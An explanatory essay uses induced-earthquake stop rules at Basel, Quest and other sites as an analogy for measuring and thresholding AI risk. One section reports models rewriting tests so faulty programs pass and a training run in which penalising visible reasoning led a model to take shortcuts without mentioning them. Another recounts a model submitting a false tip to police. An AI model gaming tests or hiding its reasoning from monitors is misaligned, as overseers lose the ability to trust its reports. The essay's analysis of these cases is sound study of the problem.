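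Those harmless faults can make most warnings false. Suppose one injection in a hundred leads to a damaging earthquake, and small tremors precede 80 per cent of those earthquakes, the same proportion as 48 out of 60. Suppose also that similar tremors accompany 20 per cent of harmless injections. Among 10,000 injections, 80 would have a justified warning and 1,980 a false one. A warning would therefore raise the chance of a damaging earthquake from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and an operator who stopped after every warning would stop unnecessarily about 24 times out of 25. The absence of a warning would lower the chance to about 0.25 per cent, but 20 damaging earthquakes would still occur without warning.

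Newer methods are designed to extract more information from the same recordings. If b is 1, ten times as many tremors should raise the expected size of the largest by one unit of magnitude. If the count keeps rising but the largest tremor doesn't grow accordingly, something in the rock may be limiting its size. *The Bound Growth of Induced Earthquakes Could De-risk Hydraulic Fracturing* applies a set of statistical tests for such a cap. The tests indicated a cap at an EGS project in Helsinki and at one British shale gas well. At another British well and at Utah FORGE, an American test site for EGS, the earthquakes were capped at first but exceeded the cap as the injection reactivated existing faults. Detecting that change as it happened would give an operator a much better reason to stop than any single tremor does.

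Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Elevated in-situ Vp/Vs preceding M > 3 hydraulic-fracturing induced earthquakes*, use the ratio of pressure-wave speed to shear-wave speed. Fluid in the rock affects the two kinds of wave differently, so the ratio can reveal rising pore pressure. In their data the pressure rose about five to ten days before the fault slipped. They suggest this is long enough to adjust the injection, though the main injection at Basel lasted only six days.

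A stop rule needs only a measurement that tends to change when the danger grows, and people who don't treat the lack of a change as proof of safety. That is much less than an earthquake prediction, which has to give the time, place and magnitude. According to USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?*, nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake. TechNews' *預測地震有曙光？* (2026) reports that even when researchers used machine learning to search records of past natural earthquakes, they found unusual patterns weeks or months before some large earthquakes but not others.

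### Magnitude 4, and 35 kilometres from the well

The location of the tremors established their cause at Basel, but it would have been misleading at Quest, a project in Alberta where Shell Canada has pumped carbon dioxide underground since August 2015 to keep it out of the atmosphere. About a million tonnes of the gas go into porous sandstone 2.1 kilometres down each year. *A Major Carbon Storage Project Has Been Linked to Magnitude-4 Earthquakes* (Starr, 2026) describes an analysis by the seismologist Ryan Schultz and his colleagues that links the project to earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 and 4.3. The earthquakes struck up to 35 kilometres from the injection, and people felt the shaking in Edmonton, about 70 kilometres from the site.

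Schultz's team needed old records to make the link. Seismologists had recorded one earthquake of magnitude 2.5 or more in the study area in the 30 years before the injection, and they recorded more than ten in the decade afterwards. The rate therefore rose at least 30-fold or so, which is in the middle of the 20-to-40-fold range that the team calculated. One earthquake is too few to estimate the background rate precisely. But even if the true rate were five or six in 30 years, about the highest plausible given that single earthquake, we would expect only about two in a decade.

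The locations also fitted, as the earthquakes moved gradually outwards from the wells and nearly all fell inside the zone where the team calculated that the pressure would have risen. In the simplest model, the distance pressure spreads grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to go twice as far. A monitoring network that is wide enough in the first year will be too small by the tenth, and a rule that counts only tremors near the well will eventually miss the largest ones.

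Some scientists had argued that carbon dioxide was less likely than wastewater to cause earthquakes, while others suspected that the carbon storage industry was too young to have caused many. Evidence from Quest, Shell's carbon storage project near Edmonton, favours the second view. *Shell's Carbon Storage Project Linked to Edmonton-Area Earthquakes, New Studies Find* (Brezden, 2026) describes two recent studies of the site, and *Public Money Backs Carbon Storage That Causes Earthquakes* (Nikiforuk, 2026) reports that both found the earthquakes getting larger and spreading farther.

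Elsewhere in Alberta, experts disagreed about whether people had caused three large earthquakes that shook the Peace River region in 2022 and 2023. The Alberta Energy Regulator first called them natural. Nikiforuk (2026) reports in *New Study Nails Industry as the Cause of Record Quake* that a later study led by geophysicists at the University of Alberta attributed them to the oil and gas industry's injection of wastewater. He describes the largest as the biggest known induced earthquake in Canada.

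Once investigators accept that people caused an earthquake, they still have to determine who was responsible. Verdon et al. (2026) compared two neighbouring wells near Reno, in the same part of Alberta. They judged the connection to one well stronger because the earthquakes followed the timing of its operations but not the other's, and because a fault ran close to it. In March 2026, more than three years after the first Peace River earthquake, the regulator and its geological survey published *Discerning between natural and induced seismicity by using evidence-scoring tools* (Reyes Canales, Hauck and colleagues, 2026), which applies a scoring method to the Reno earthquakes and another sequence. Even though seismology has physical units and long records, attribution can take years when there is no obvious well near the earthquake.

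### What AI developers could measure

AI developers and governments can choose from four main kinds of measurement: tests of what a model can do, reports of incidents, data on how people use the model, and studies of whole populations. Like the Basel readings, a good measurement would have a stable unit and a known background rate, arrive quickly, and point to a cause.

Capability tests do best on speed and cause, because a developer can run them before release and knows which model produced the answers. Their units are weaker, since a score of 80 per cent on one test isn't comparable with 80 per cent on another. METR uses something closer to a physical unit, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. But it couldn't find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5. Seismologists have the same problem when shaking exceeds the range of their instrument.

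The background rate for a capability test is what people can already do without the model. If a criminal with a search engine gets just as far, a high-scoring model adds little danger, so testers need a comparison group as well as a score. Even then, they have measured ability, not harm. The nearest equivalent at Basel was the pressure at the top of the well, which the engineers controlled and could read at any moment. From it they could tell how hard they were pushing on the rock, but not whether a large fault lay nearby.

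Incident reports describe actual harm, or at least actual misbehaviour, but they have no magnitude, so a wrong refund and an emptied bank account each count as one incident. Reports also become more common when more people use AI, when newspapers take an interest or when a company adds a complaints button. Calculating a rate requires the number of conversations, which usually only the developer knows.

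Seismologists account for missed events by estimating a network's magnitude of completeness, the size above which it detects essentially everything. They can then ignore smaller events, whose count is unreliable, and rely on the count of the larger ones. Nakata and colleagues put this magnitude at about 0.8 for The Geysers in California, and at about 0 for the Patua field when all 18 borehole sensors were working. Collections of AI incidents have no comparable figure, so ten reports of a certain kind might represent ten cases or ten thousand.

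The delay can also be very long. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Two months is more than 40,000 times as long as the slowest automatic alert at Basel took. The tip did no great damage because it was marked as spam, but spam filters don't establish who sent a message. Anthropic was unusually well placed to find out, because the incident came from its own evaluations and internal use. When someone outside the company uses a model to do the same thing, the police may never learn that a model was involved.

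Usage data could come almost as quickly as the Basel alerts. A developer's computers already process every conversation on its service, so a second program can check each one for signs of trouble. But dangerous conversations are so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose again that a model gives seriously dangerous advice once in ten million conversations, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of these cases while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a thousand. A billion conversations would produce 99 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Seismologists reduce false alarms by requiring several stations to detect the same event. A developer can similarly look for other signs from the same account, but this works only if the signs are independent and the user hasn't spread the activity over several accounts.

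Usage data also covers only the conversation. It may show that someone asked for a persuasive letter to a pensioner, but not whether the pensioner sent any money. If a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run a copy, the developer receives no usage data from those copies.

### Harm without an incident

Some ground movements don't register on a seismograph. University of Calgary's *UCalgary research uncovers first ‘slow-slip’ earthquakes related to fracking* (2022) describes two in north-eastern British Columbia whose timing seemed to match nearby fracking. The faults slipped over several days, moving the ground by a few centimetres and releasing as much energy as an earthquake of about magnitude 5. Seismographs in the area detected no shaking, according to CTV News' *Largest slow-slip earthquake directly linked to fracking recorded in Western Canada*.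 Researchers found the slips by comparing satellite measurements of ground height. Slow slips like these usually do little harm, but they show that a sensitive network can miss a large event if it records only sudden ones.

Like the satellite, population studies of AI's effects can detect changes that individuals wouldn't think to report, such as a change in the job market. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to people whom employers never hired, rather than to layoffs. Unlike someone who loses a job to a machine, a person who would otherwise have been hired has no incident to describe to a journalist.

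Jobs are an excellent unit here, but the background rate is hard to establish. The report also counted a fall of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023. The shortfall of 1.5 million, however, depends on where the old trend would have led, which nobody can observe. In a workforce of 70 million, misjudging the trend by 0.3 percentage points a year for seven years would create or remove a gap of about the same size. Employment in the rest of the economy grew by 4.4 million after April 2023, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. Interest rates, overhiring after the pandemic and work moving abroad are still possible explanations besides AI, which the report itself offers only as a possible cause.

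An experiment can establish the cause much more firmly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot on 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

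Nobody could have found this by watching opinion polls. A simple poll of 3,160 people has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way, so it couldn't reliably detect a shift of one point. Even if the shift did show up, the poll couldn't show whether the chatbot, the news, the weather or the price of petrol had caused it. The experimenters knew what the chatbot was doing and to whom, but a government that suspected a commercial chatbot of something similar would need the company's cooperation to find out.

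The result is also mildly reassuring, which is another reason to run such experiments. Covert persuasion sounds more sinister than open argument, so without this result a regulator might have put all its effort into covert persuasion, even though it had the weaker effect. But the experiment covered one policy and lasted eight weeks, so it can't rule out effects that take years. A one-point shift could also still matter in a close vote if it reached everyone.

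No single measure on this list could do for AI what magnitude did at Basel. Capability tests and usage data are available quickly enough to trigger a halt in time, but they measure harm only indirectly. Population studies measure the harm itself, but often after the model has gone out of use. They can still correct the faster measures, for example by showing that a widely feared warning sign had no effect on people. For that, researchers need records from before a model's release, just as Schultz needed records from the quiet decades before Quest. People have used AI in offices for several years, so it is already late to start collecting these records for white-collar work.

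### A measurement that changes the model

Training can make an AI model's failures harder to detect with the measure used to decide when to halt it, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. If the engineers at Basel had stopped the pumps at every tremor above a certain size, the faults would not have adapted to that rule by slipping more quietly.

Developers often train a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting its parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Models trained this way sometimes take shortcuts. For example, a model asked to repair a program might rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut may appear openly in that reasoning. The reasoning is therefore a valuable measurement, because developers can read it to count the shortcuts.

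If the score is lowered whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, training makes both honest attempts and unmentioned shortcuts more common, because neither is penalized. When the honest solution is hard and it is easy not to mention a shortcut, much of the apparent improvement may come from the model no longer mentioning shortcuts it still takes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, and a developer who counted only those would have reported a great success. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The fall therefore didn't show that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, and counting the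 ones it discussed had become a less reliable way to find those that remained.

People respond to measurement too. Residents of Basel who had lived through the ML 3.4 earthquake probably noticed later tremors that they would once have taken for a lorry, so the same shaking could produce more calls. An operator under pressure might argue for whichever magnitude scale gives the lower number. But those reactions affect the reporting, which can be checked against the seismometers. When training teaches a model to leave things out of its reasoning, the reasoning itself becomes a less accurate measure, while the readings appear to improve.

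Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Keeping a measurement out of training only partly protects it, because using it to choose between models can also make it less reliable. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, reads the reasoning of each and releases the one that mentions the fewest shortcuts. The developer has not penalised any reasoning, but may have picked the version that is best at leaving its shortcuts out. The engineers at Basel did not have this problem, because acting on a seismometer reading did not make the next one less reliable. For AI developers, the safest course is to hold back at least one test from both training and choosing between versions, and to replace it once it has influenced a decision.

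## Setting the threshold for a stop

After choosing what to measure, an operator still has to decide which reading means stop. At Basel, the operator drew up a table with four levels, each with its own action. Ladner and colleagues give the figures in their slides, and Bachmann and colleagues give the colours.

| Level | Local magnitude | Peak ground velocity | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 2.3 | Below 0.5 mm/s | Pump as planned |
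| Yellow | 2.3 or more | Up to 2.0 mm/s | Tell the drilling supervisor; keep pumping, but no faster |
| Orange | Up to 2.9 | Up to 5.0 mm/s | Tell the supervisor; bring the pressure down to where the first tremors began, or below it, by pumping slowly, stopping the pumps or letting water out |
| Red | Above 2.9 | Above 5.0 mm/s | Tell the supervisor; stop pumping; let water out until the pressure at the wellhead is as low as it will go |

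Each level also had a non-numerical entry for the public's response. A tremor of magnitude 2.5 fit both yellow and orange, so the engineers had to use ground velocity or the public's response to choose between them. A tremor of 0.45 mm/s was green, although it exceeded the building permit's daytime limit of 0.4 mm/s. The permit's short-term exception was five times that limit, or 2.0 mm/s, which may be where the top of the yellow level came from.

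The red level of 5 mm/s matches a German building standard. Bundesverband Geothermie's *BVG-Richtlinie Seismizität bei Geothermieprojekten* (2026), a guideline from the German geothermal industry association, says that engineers can rule out even plaster cracks when shaking at a house's foundations stays below 5 mm/s. The red level at Basel therefore began roughly where cosmetic damage becomes possible. Structural damage starts at around 70 mm/s.

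Lee gives a different red level, above magnitude 3.5, from a five-step table in the operator's 2006 planning documents. That table deals largely with whom to inform. The better-supported threshold for stopping the pumps is 2.9. It appears in the operator's slides, and Mignan, Broccardo and colleagues (2017) also give it in *Induced seismicity closed-form traffic light system for actuarial decision-making*, citing a 2008 paper by Häring and his team. With a limit of 3.5, the largest earthquake at Basel would not have counted as red by magnitude.

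A stop threshold based on ground velocity needs to specify which stations count, because the same earthquake can exceed it at one station and not at another. *Ground motion and macroseismic intensities of a seismic event* (Ripperger, Kästli and colleagues, 2009) lists the velocities that 29 stations recorded during the ML 3.4 earthquake. Only nine recorded more than 5 mm/s, the red threshold. The highest reading was 13.9 mm/s, about two kilometres from the epicentre. The station almost directly above the earthquake recorded 4.9 mm/s, while one on loose sediment nearly five kilometres away recorded 10.2 mm/s.

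### Borrowed from El Salvador

Basel's scheme came from the Berlín geothermal field in eastern El Salvador, where Shell and the local company LaGeo stimulated a well between June 2003 and January 2004. Bommer, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *Control of Hazard Due to Seismicity Induced by a Hot Fractured Rock*, describe how they set the scheme's limits. They found no published guidance on how much induced shaking to allow, so they turned to the rules for blasting, pile-driving and traffic. Blasting once or several times a day seemed the closest match.

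They also looked at what the shaking might damage. A survey of 13 communities found many small, poorly maintained houses, some made of adobe (sun-dried brick). The team estimated that shaking of about 50 mm/s would begin to damage adobe houses, and that 120 mm/s would damage about 80 per cent of them. Their scale ran from 1 mm/s, "just perceptible", to 120 mm/s, "damaging". They checked it against newspaper reports of a series of natural earthquakes in 1999, in which shaking of 20 mm/s had led schools to suspend classes and 80 mm/s had damaged some weak adobe houses. They acknowledge that the limits still involved a good deal of expert judgement.

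The Berlín light also depended on the number of tremors, because a long series of weak ones can upset people more than a single stronger one. The team plotted the number of tremors against their size. The light stayed green if the tremors were too weak for people to notice, or if noticeable ones were no more frequent than natural ones had been before the project. It turned red if the shaking was strong enough to start damaging buildings. Basel's table left out the count and applied to each tremor separately.

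The light stayed green during all three injections at Berlín, so the project didn't test what would happen at amber or red. An earthquake of ML 4.4 struck two weeks after the second injection ended, almost three kilometres from the well. Bommer and colleagues left its cause open. The earthquake shook one school at 160 mm/s, above the level they had labelled damaging, but nobody reported damage. They attributed this to the school's reinforced masonry and the very short duration of the shaking.

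Lee reports that Bob Worrall of Geothermal Explorers proposed the Berlín system to Basel's advisory board in September 2005. The operator then set much lower limits, because it was working under a city and Swiss drilling permits were stricter. Basel's red level for ground velocity was one twenty-fourth of Berlín's figure for damaging shaking. The choice of system was reasonable at the time because, as Bachmann and colleagues note, similar projects had used no other. But nobody had yet had to use it to stop a project.

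### Too little margin

The limits at Basel were based on how much shaking people and buildings could tolerate. The engineers compared each tremor with those limits after it happened, so stopping at a limit would keep the shaking tolerable only if no larger tremor followed.

The largest earthquake before the pumps stopped was ML 2.6. The largest afterwards was ML 3.4, which released about 16 times as much energy, or about 11 times if the earlier one was 2.7, as some seismologists estimate. According to Lee, the 2009 risk study found that in most stimulation projects the largest earthquake after injection exceeded the largest during it, and that the difference was greatest at Basel. Ripperger and colleagues conclude that an alarm system for suspending pumping cannot manage the risk if the largest earthquakes come after pumping has stopped.

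The operator could have anticipated this, because the paper that introduced the traffic light also contained a warning about the system's main weakness. In that paper, Bommer and colleagues discussed the ML 4.4 earthquake at Berlín and pointed out that the largest earthquakes at some earlier projects had come after injection stopped. They cited the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, a waste-injection site near Denver, as the best-documented case.

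Adding a safety margin to the threshold would have meant injecting much less water. To keep every earthquake at or below magnitude 2.9 even if magnitudes later rose by 0.8, the engineers would have had to stop at 2.1. With b at 1.58, its value during the injection, tremors of 2.1 or more are about 18 times as common as those of 2.9 or more. The operator would therefore typically have reached the lower limit after pumping about an eighteenth as much water, and would have opened far less rock. Even that margin might have been too small, because 0.8 was only the largest rise anyone had recorded.

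### From an accepted chance to a volume of water

An alternative is to decide how likely a damaging earthquake may be and work back to how much water that allows. The expected number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more during an injection is

N = V × 10^(Σ − bM)

where V is the volume of water in cubic metres and b is the slope of the Gutenberg–Richter law. Σ is the seismogenic index, which measures how readily the rock at a site produces earthquakes. Wenzel and Shapiro (2011), in *Tectonic and Induced Seismicity*, relate it to how close the rock already is to slipping, how it stores fluid and how many faults it contains. If earthquakes occur independently of one another, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N).

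Mignan and colleagues fitted Basel's tremors with b at 1.58 and Σ at 0.10, while an earlier study had put Σ at 0.4. These values go with moment magnitude, on which Basel's largest earthquake was Mw 3.1. For the 11,500 cubic metres that went down the well, the lower index gives

N = 11,500 × 10^(0.10 − 1.58 × 3.1) ≈ 0.18

and a chance of about 17 per cent. The higher index gives 31 per cent. Both are far above the one in 450 that came from counting the very smallest tremors. This calculation starts from tremors of magnitude 0.8 and above, which the instruments recorded much more completely, so it doesn't have to stretch the law as far.

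Turned round, the formula gives the volume at which to stop.

| Accepted chance of an earthquake of Mw 3.1 or more | Stop after (Σ = 0.10) | Stop after (Σ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 m³ | 320 m³ |
| 5% | 3,200 m³ | 1,600 m³ |
| 10% | 6,600 m³ | 3,300 m³ |
| 20% | 14,000 m³ | 7,000 m³ |

The operator had planned to inject for 21 days but stopped after six. At the same average rate, the full programme would have used about 40,000 cubic metres of water. The chance of an earthquake as large as the one on 8 December would have been 47 per cent with the lower index and 72 per cent with the higher.

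These values come from Basel's own tremors, so an engineer planning the injection would have had to borrow values from other sites. Values fitted to the 2012 injection at Newberry, a volcano in Oregon, give a 6 per cent chance for the same volume and magnitude, while those for Australia's Cooper Basin give 94 per cent. Even ignoring the differences between magnitude scales, that range is too wide to be a basis for deciding whether to start, so the estimate has to improve as the tremors come in.

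The table also leaves out earthquakes that happen after the stop. In the model that Mignan and colleagues use, the rate of tremors falls exponentially once the pumps are off, with an average delay of 1.12 days at Basel. The stop is therefore followed by as many tremors as another 1.12 days of pumping at the final flow rate would have caused. At Basel's peak flow of 3,750 litres a minute, that is equivalent to injecting about 6,000 cubic metres more, over half of everything the engineers injected. They had cut the flow before they stopped, so the true figure should be lower.

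The model keeps b constant after the stop, although Bachmann and colleagues found that it dropped to 1.15. With that lower b and a stop at full flow, the later tremors alone would have about a 60 per cent chance of including an earthquake of Mw 3.1 or more.

### Traffic lights that look ahead

An adaptive traffic light replaces the fixed table with a forecast. Instruments record the flow, the pressure and the tremors, and a computer uses these measurements to update its estimates of values such as Σ and b. It then forecasts the earthquakes of the next few hours and estimates how strongly they would shake the ground and what damage they would do. If the risk is too high, the operator pumps less or stops, even if no single tremor has yet been alarming.

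*Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of fluid-induced seismicity* (Broccardo, Mignan and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to forecast tremors before a site has produced much data of its own. The method starts with the spread of parameter values from earlier injections and experts' views of what is physically possible, then adjusts those values to fit the site as tremors arrive. On the Basel data, it forecast the number of tremors and the largest magnitude well over short periods.

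*Validating induced seismicity forecast models* tested two forecasting models on the records from Basel and Soultz, with updates every six hours. Neither model was better in every respect, and both tended to forecast too few earthquakes around the time the well was closed and shortly afterwards. Basel's fixed levels failed in that same period, so an adaptive traffic light still needs a margin.

Mignan and colleagues derive the stopping magnitude from a limit on deaths. They start with a common limit for hazardous installations, a one-in-a-million chance that a representative person dies. They assume that one person in ten would die if a building collapsed, so the chance of a collapse may be at most one in 100,000. For a weak building directly above an injection four kilometres down, they calculate that an earthquake of about magnitude 5.8 would be needed to cause a collapse.

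The next step uses the Gutenberg–Richter law. Suppose the operator stops at the first tremor of some magnitude m. By then the injection should have produced about one earthquake of that size, and the law gives the expected number of larger ones. If Y is the accepted chance, and we ignore earthquakes after the stop, the right stopping magnitude is

m = 5.8 + log₁₀(Y) / b

With Y at one in 100,000 and b at 1.58, the operator should stop at magnitude 2.6. If b is 1.15, the limit falls to about 1.5, because a lower b means more large earthquakes for each small one. The full formula first subtracts the risk from earthquakes after the stop, which lowers the limit from 2.6 to about 2.4 at Basel's peak flow. At roughly twice that flow, the formula has no solution, because the earthquakes after the stop would account for all of the allowed risk. A stop rule may therefore need to limit the pumping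 rate as well as the size of the tremors.

Mignan and colleagues observe that Basel's red level of 2.9 was nearly right by this standard. But the standard concerns deaths, and the project ended because of cracked plaster, frightened residents and the prospect of more. A threshold can be sensible for one kind of harm and much too lax for another.

Their model also casts doubt on the middle of Basel's table. In the model, the risk depends mainly on the total volume injected, so pumping more slowly mostly postpones the stop. Operators commonly slow down anyway, and Mignan and colleagues concede that a better model might show a benefit. Their model fitted the tremors at Basel well but fitted those from one injection at Newberry poorly. Even where the model is right, the limit holds only on average over many injections, and a city may have only one.

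A strict limit also costs money, because the operator will abandon more wells. *Autonomous decision-making against induced seismicity in deep fluid injections* (Mignan, Broccardo and colleagues, 2018) adds the cost of lost wells to the price of electricity. In its example, a lost well costs 21.9 million francs and a successful plant produces 1.38 billion kilowatt-hours over 30 years. If half of all wells fail the safety limit, the price has to rise by about 1.6 centimes per kilowatt-hour. Selling the waste heat is worth about 7 centimes per kilowatt-hour, so drilling near customers still pays unless the chance of losing the well exceeds about 80 per cent, or a lower figure for a risk-averse firm.

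### Who chooses the acceptable damage

No formula can determine how much risk to accept. Bachmann and colleagues call this an entrepreneurial or political decision, and regulators have made it very differently. Bundesverband Geothermie reports stop thresholds from ML 0.1 to ML 4, an almost millionfold difference in energy, and sees no geological reason for the spread.

To make such limits consistent, Schultz, Beroza and Ellsworth (2021), in *A risk-based approach for managing hydraulic fracturing–induced seismicity*, simulated how many people in the Eagle Ford gas region of Texas would feel an earthquake or suffer damage from it. They then chose red levels that would produce the same impact everywhere. The levels ranged from Mw 2.0 to 5.0, mostly because some places have many more people than others. A single limit would have been too strict in the sparsely populated areas or too lax in the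 crowded ones. The results depended most on how large an earthquake they assumed could follow, which Basel's table left out.

Bundesverband Geothermie would rather abandon magnitude limits. It argues that regulators judge noise and dust by what reaches people, so they should judge earthquakes by ground velocity. But Mignan and colleagues point out that forecasting a larger earthquake with the Gutenberg–Richter law requires converting ground velocity to magnitude.

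The association recommends the six-step scheme of Rhineland-Palatinate for the whole of Germany. Under it, a plant reports tremors that reach 0.2 mm/s and reduces its flow at 0.5 mm/s. It shuts down gradually after one tremor above 20 mm/s or five above 10 mm/s. The scheme was written for plants in operation. Its final step is laxer than Basel's, but its early steps are stricter. Its limits came out of a public mediation that included operators, authorities and citizens' groups, whereas residents had no part in choosing the levels at Basel.

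The authority behind a limit matters as well as its value. In Germany, a traffic-light protocol binds the operator once it is part of an approved operating plan. Clean Air Task Force's *Induced Seismicity Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for regulators to require such protocols for all next-generation geothermal projects.

### What AI thresholds measure

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds. Anthropic, for example, has one for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's September 2026 system card. Such thresholds describe what a model can contribute but leave out how many people would try to misuse it, how many would succeed and how much harm they would do.

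Testers often judge a model's ability by asking it questions. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent on the full test.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a less dramatic result from a trial in a real laboratory. The 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with or without help from AI models, and the help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Beginners may need other skills more than correct answers, such as asking the right question, recognising a bad reply and handling the equipment.

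With about 76 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, so it doesn't prove that the models were harmless. Developers have also since released much stronger models than the mid-2025 ones it tested. But the trial does show that a high score on a written test can't serve as a measure of real-world harm. Geothermal engineers use measurements from past earthquakes to convert magnitude into shaking and shaking into damage. AI developers need similar measurements to link a test score to the number of people who could build a weapon.

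### Margins in AI thresholds

At Basel the danger rose after the reading that led to the stop. A model can also become more dangerous after its tests, because users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 tried to allow for this. It required a full new assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) or six months' worth of improvements in drawing out a model's abilities. Both limits are definite, but nobody knows how to convert a fourfold increase in effective compute into a change in risk, as b lets seismologists do for a step in magnitude.

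Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and not on what it had observed in current ones. Basel's table lacked this sort of margin because it had no row for an earthquake that an engineer only expected, such as one of magnitude 3.4.

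Some measurements supported the forecast. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But a forecast is harder to check than an instrument reading. Anyone with Basel's tremor records can recalculate Σ and b, whereas outsiders can't check METR's estimate because of Anthropic's redactions. A company can also avoid triggering a rule based on its own forecast by not making the forecast. A stronger rule would require the company to publish its forecast at regular intervals, with a probability, so that others could compare it with what happened.

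Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses a scheme much more like a traffic light. The July 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the lines, it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and above the red line it has to suspend development or deployment. The laboratory placed every model it tested in the green or yellow zone. The distance between the lines is an adequate margin only if the next model can't cross both at once. Models arrive in steps, so one could cross both, whereas a geothermal operator can stop partway through an injection.

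### Proposals for explicit risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that developers also state how much risk they accept. For example, a company might commit that its model will not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They think such limits are better founded than capability thresholds but harder to assess reliably, so they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. Mignan and colleagues similarly convert an accepted chance of death into an earthquake magnitude.

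California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. This is only half of a risk threshold, because the law doesn't set an acceptable probability. It also lets each developer define its own capability thresholds. Geopower was in a similar position, since the permit limited vibration but the company set the levels at which it would slow or stop the pumps.

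A threshold stated as a probability would be hard to apply with today's evidence. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 per cent chance of one or more dangerous failures, and has run 100,000 tests without seeing any. The true failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000, so the developer would have to stop after about 335 conversations. Even if the developer knew that the true rate was one in ten million, it could allow only about 100,000 conversations, which is very few for a public service.

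A 1 per cent limit would be far too strict for a failure such as one piece of bad medical advice, and the developer should instead accept a certain number of such failures per million users. The same limit is far too high for a failure that could kill thousands of people, and no feasible number of tests without a failure could show that the risk was low enough. The developer would need other evidence, for example that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the harm or that a separate safeguard would block an attempt to cause it.

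## Scaling up in stages

When nobody can work out a safe limit in advance, an operator can start small, see what happens and then do a little more. Each step has to be small enough that people could tolerate the worst it is likely to cause. It also has to be large and long enough to reveal something about the next one, and sometimes no step meets both conditions.

### Full flow on the fifth day

The engineers at Basel did increase the flow in steps. They began with the small trial in November 2006, and they raised the flow gradually during the main injection. Wiemer and colleagues report that it reached a maximum of 3,300 litres a minute on the fifth day. But the main injection was continuous, and people felt the ML 2.6 earthquake within about two days of the maximum.

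It is hard to learn from each step without pausing after it, because the rock responds late. Given the average delay of 1.12 days that Mignan and colleagues found, about 59 per cent of the delayed tremors would have arrived during a one-day pause, and about 93 per cent during a three-day pause. Earthquakes of ML 3.0 or above were still happening two months later, so even a three-day pause would have been too short to show the slowest effects.

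The engineers could still have learned a lot, at little risk, by pausing after the first tenth of the water, 1,150 cubic metres. With the values that fit Basel's own tremors, a b of 1.58 and a seismogenic index of 0.10, that volume would typically cause about 79 tremors of magnitude 0.8 or more, with a 1.8 per cent chance of an earthquake of Mw 3.1 or more. The standard error of b is roughly b/√N for N tremors, or 0.18 here. When the law is extended from magnitude 0.8 to 3.1, this error changes the expected number of earthquakes by a factor of about 2.6 either way. The engineers could then have put the chance of an earthquake of Mw 3.1 or more, over the full 11,500 cubic metres, at between 7 and 37 per cent.

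This assumes that the rest of the rock behaves like the first part. It also leaves open what the engineers would have done with the answer. In Bundesamt für Energie's *Erdwärme aus grosser Tiefe sicher nutzen* (2024), Stefan Wiemer, the director of the Swiss Seismological Service, says that with today's forecasting system they would have stopped a day or two before the earthquakes that people felt, but would not have created a heat exchanger either. Better staging might therefore have prevented the earthquake without saving the project.

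### Helsinki, 2018

The energy company St1 wanted to supply 20 to 40 megawatts of heat to a district-heating network from a site in Espoo, about five kilometres from the centre of Helsinki. *Hydraulic conductivity of the crystalline crust* (Kukkonen, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers injected 18,160 cubic metres of water into a well more than six kilometres deep between 4 June and 23 July 2018. They worked upwards from the bottom in five stages, sealing off 100 to 200 metres of the well at a time. They pumped at 400 to 800 litres a minute, at most a quarter of Basel's peak rate, and had to stop if an earthquake exceeded ML 2.1.

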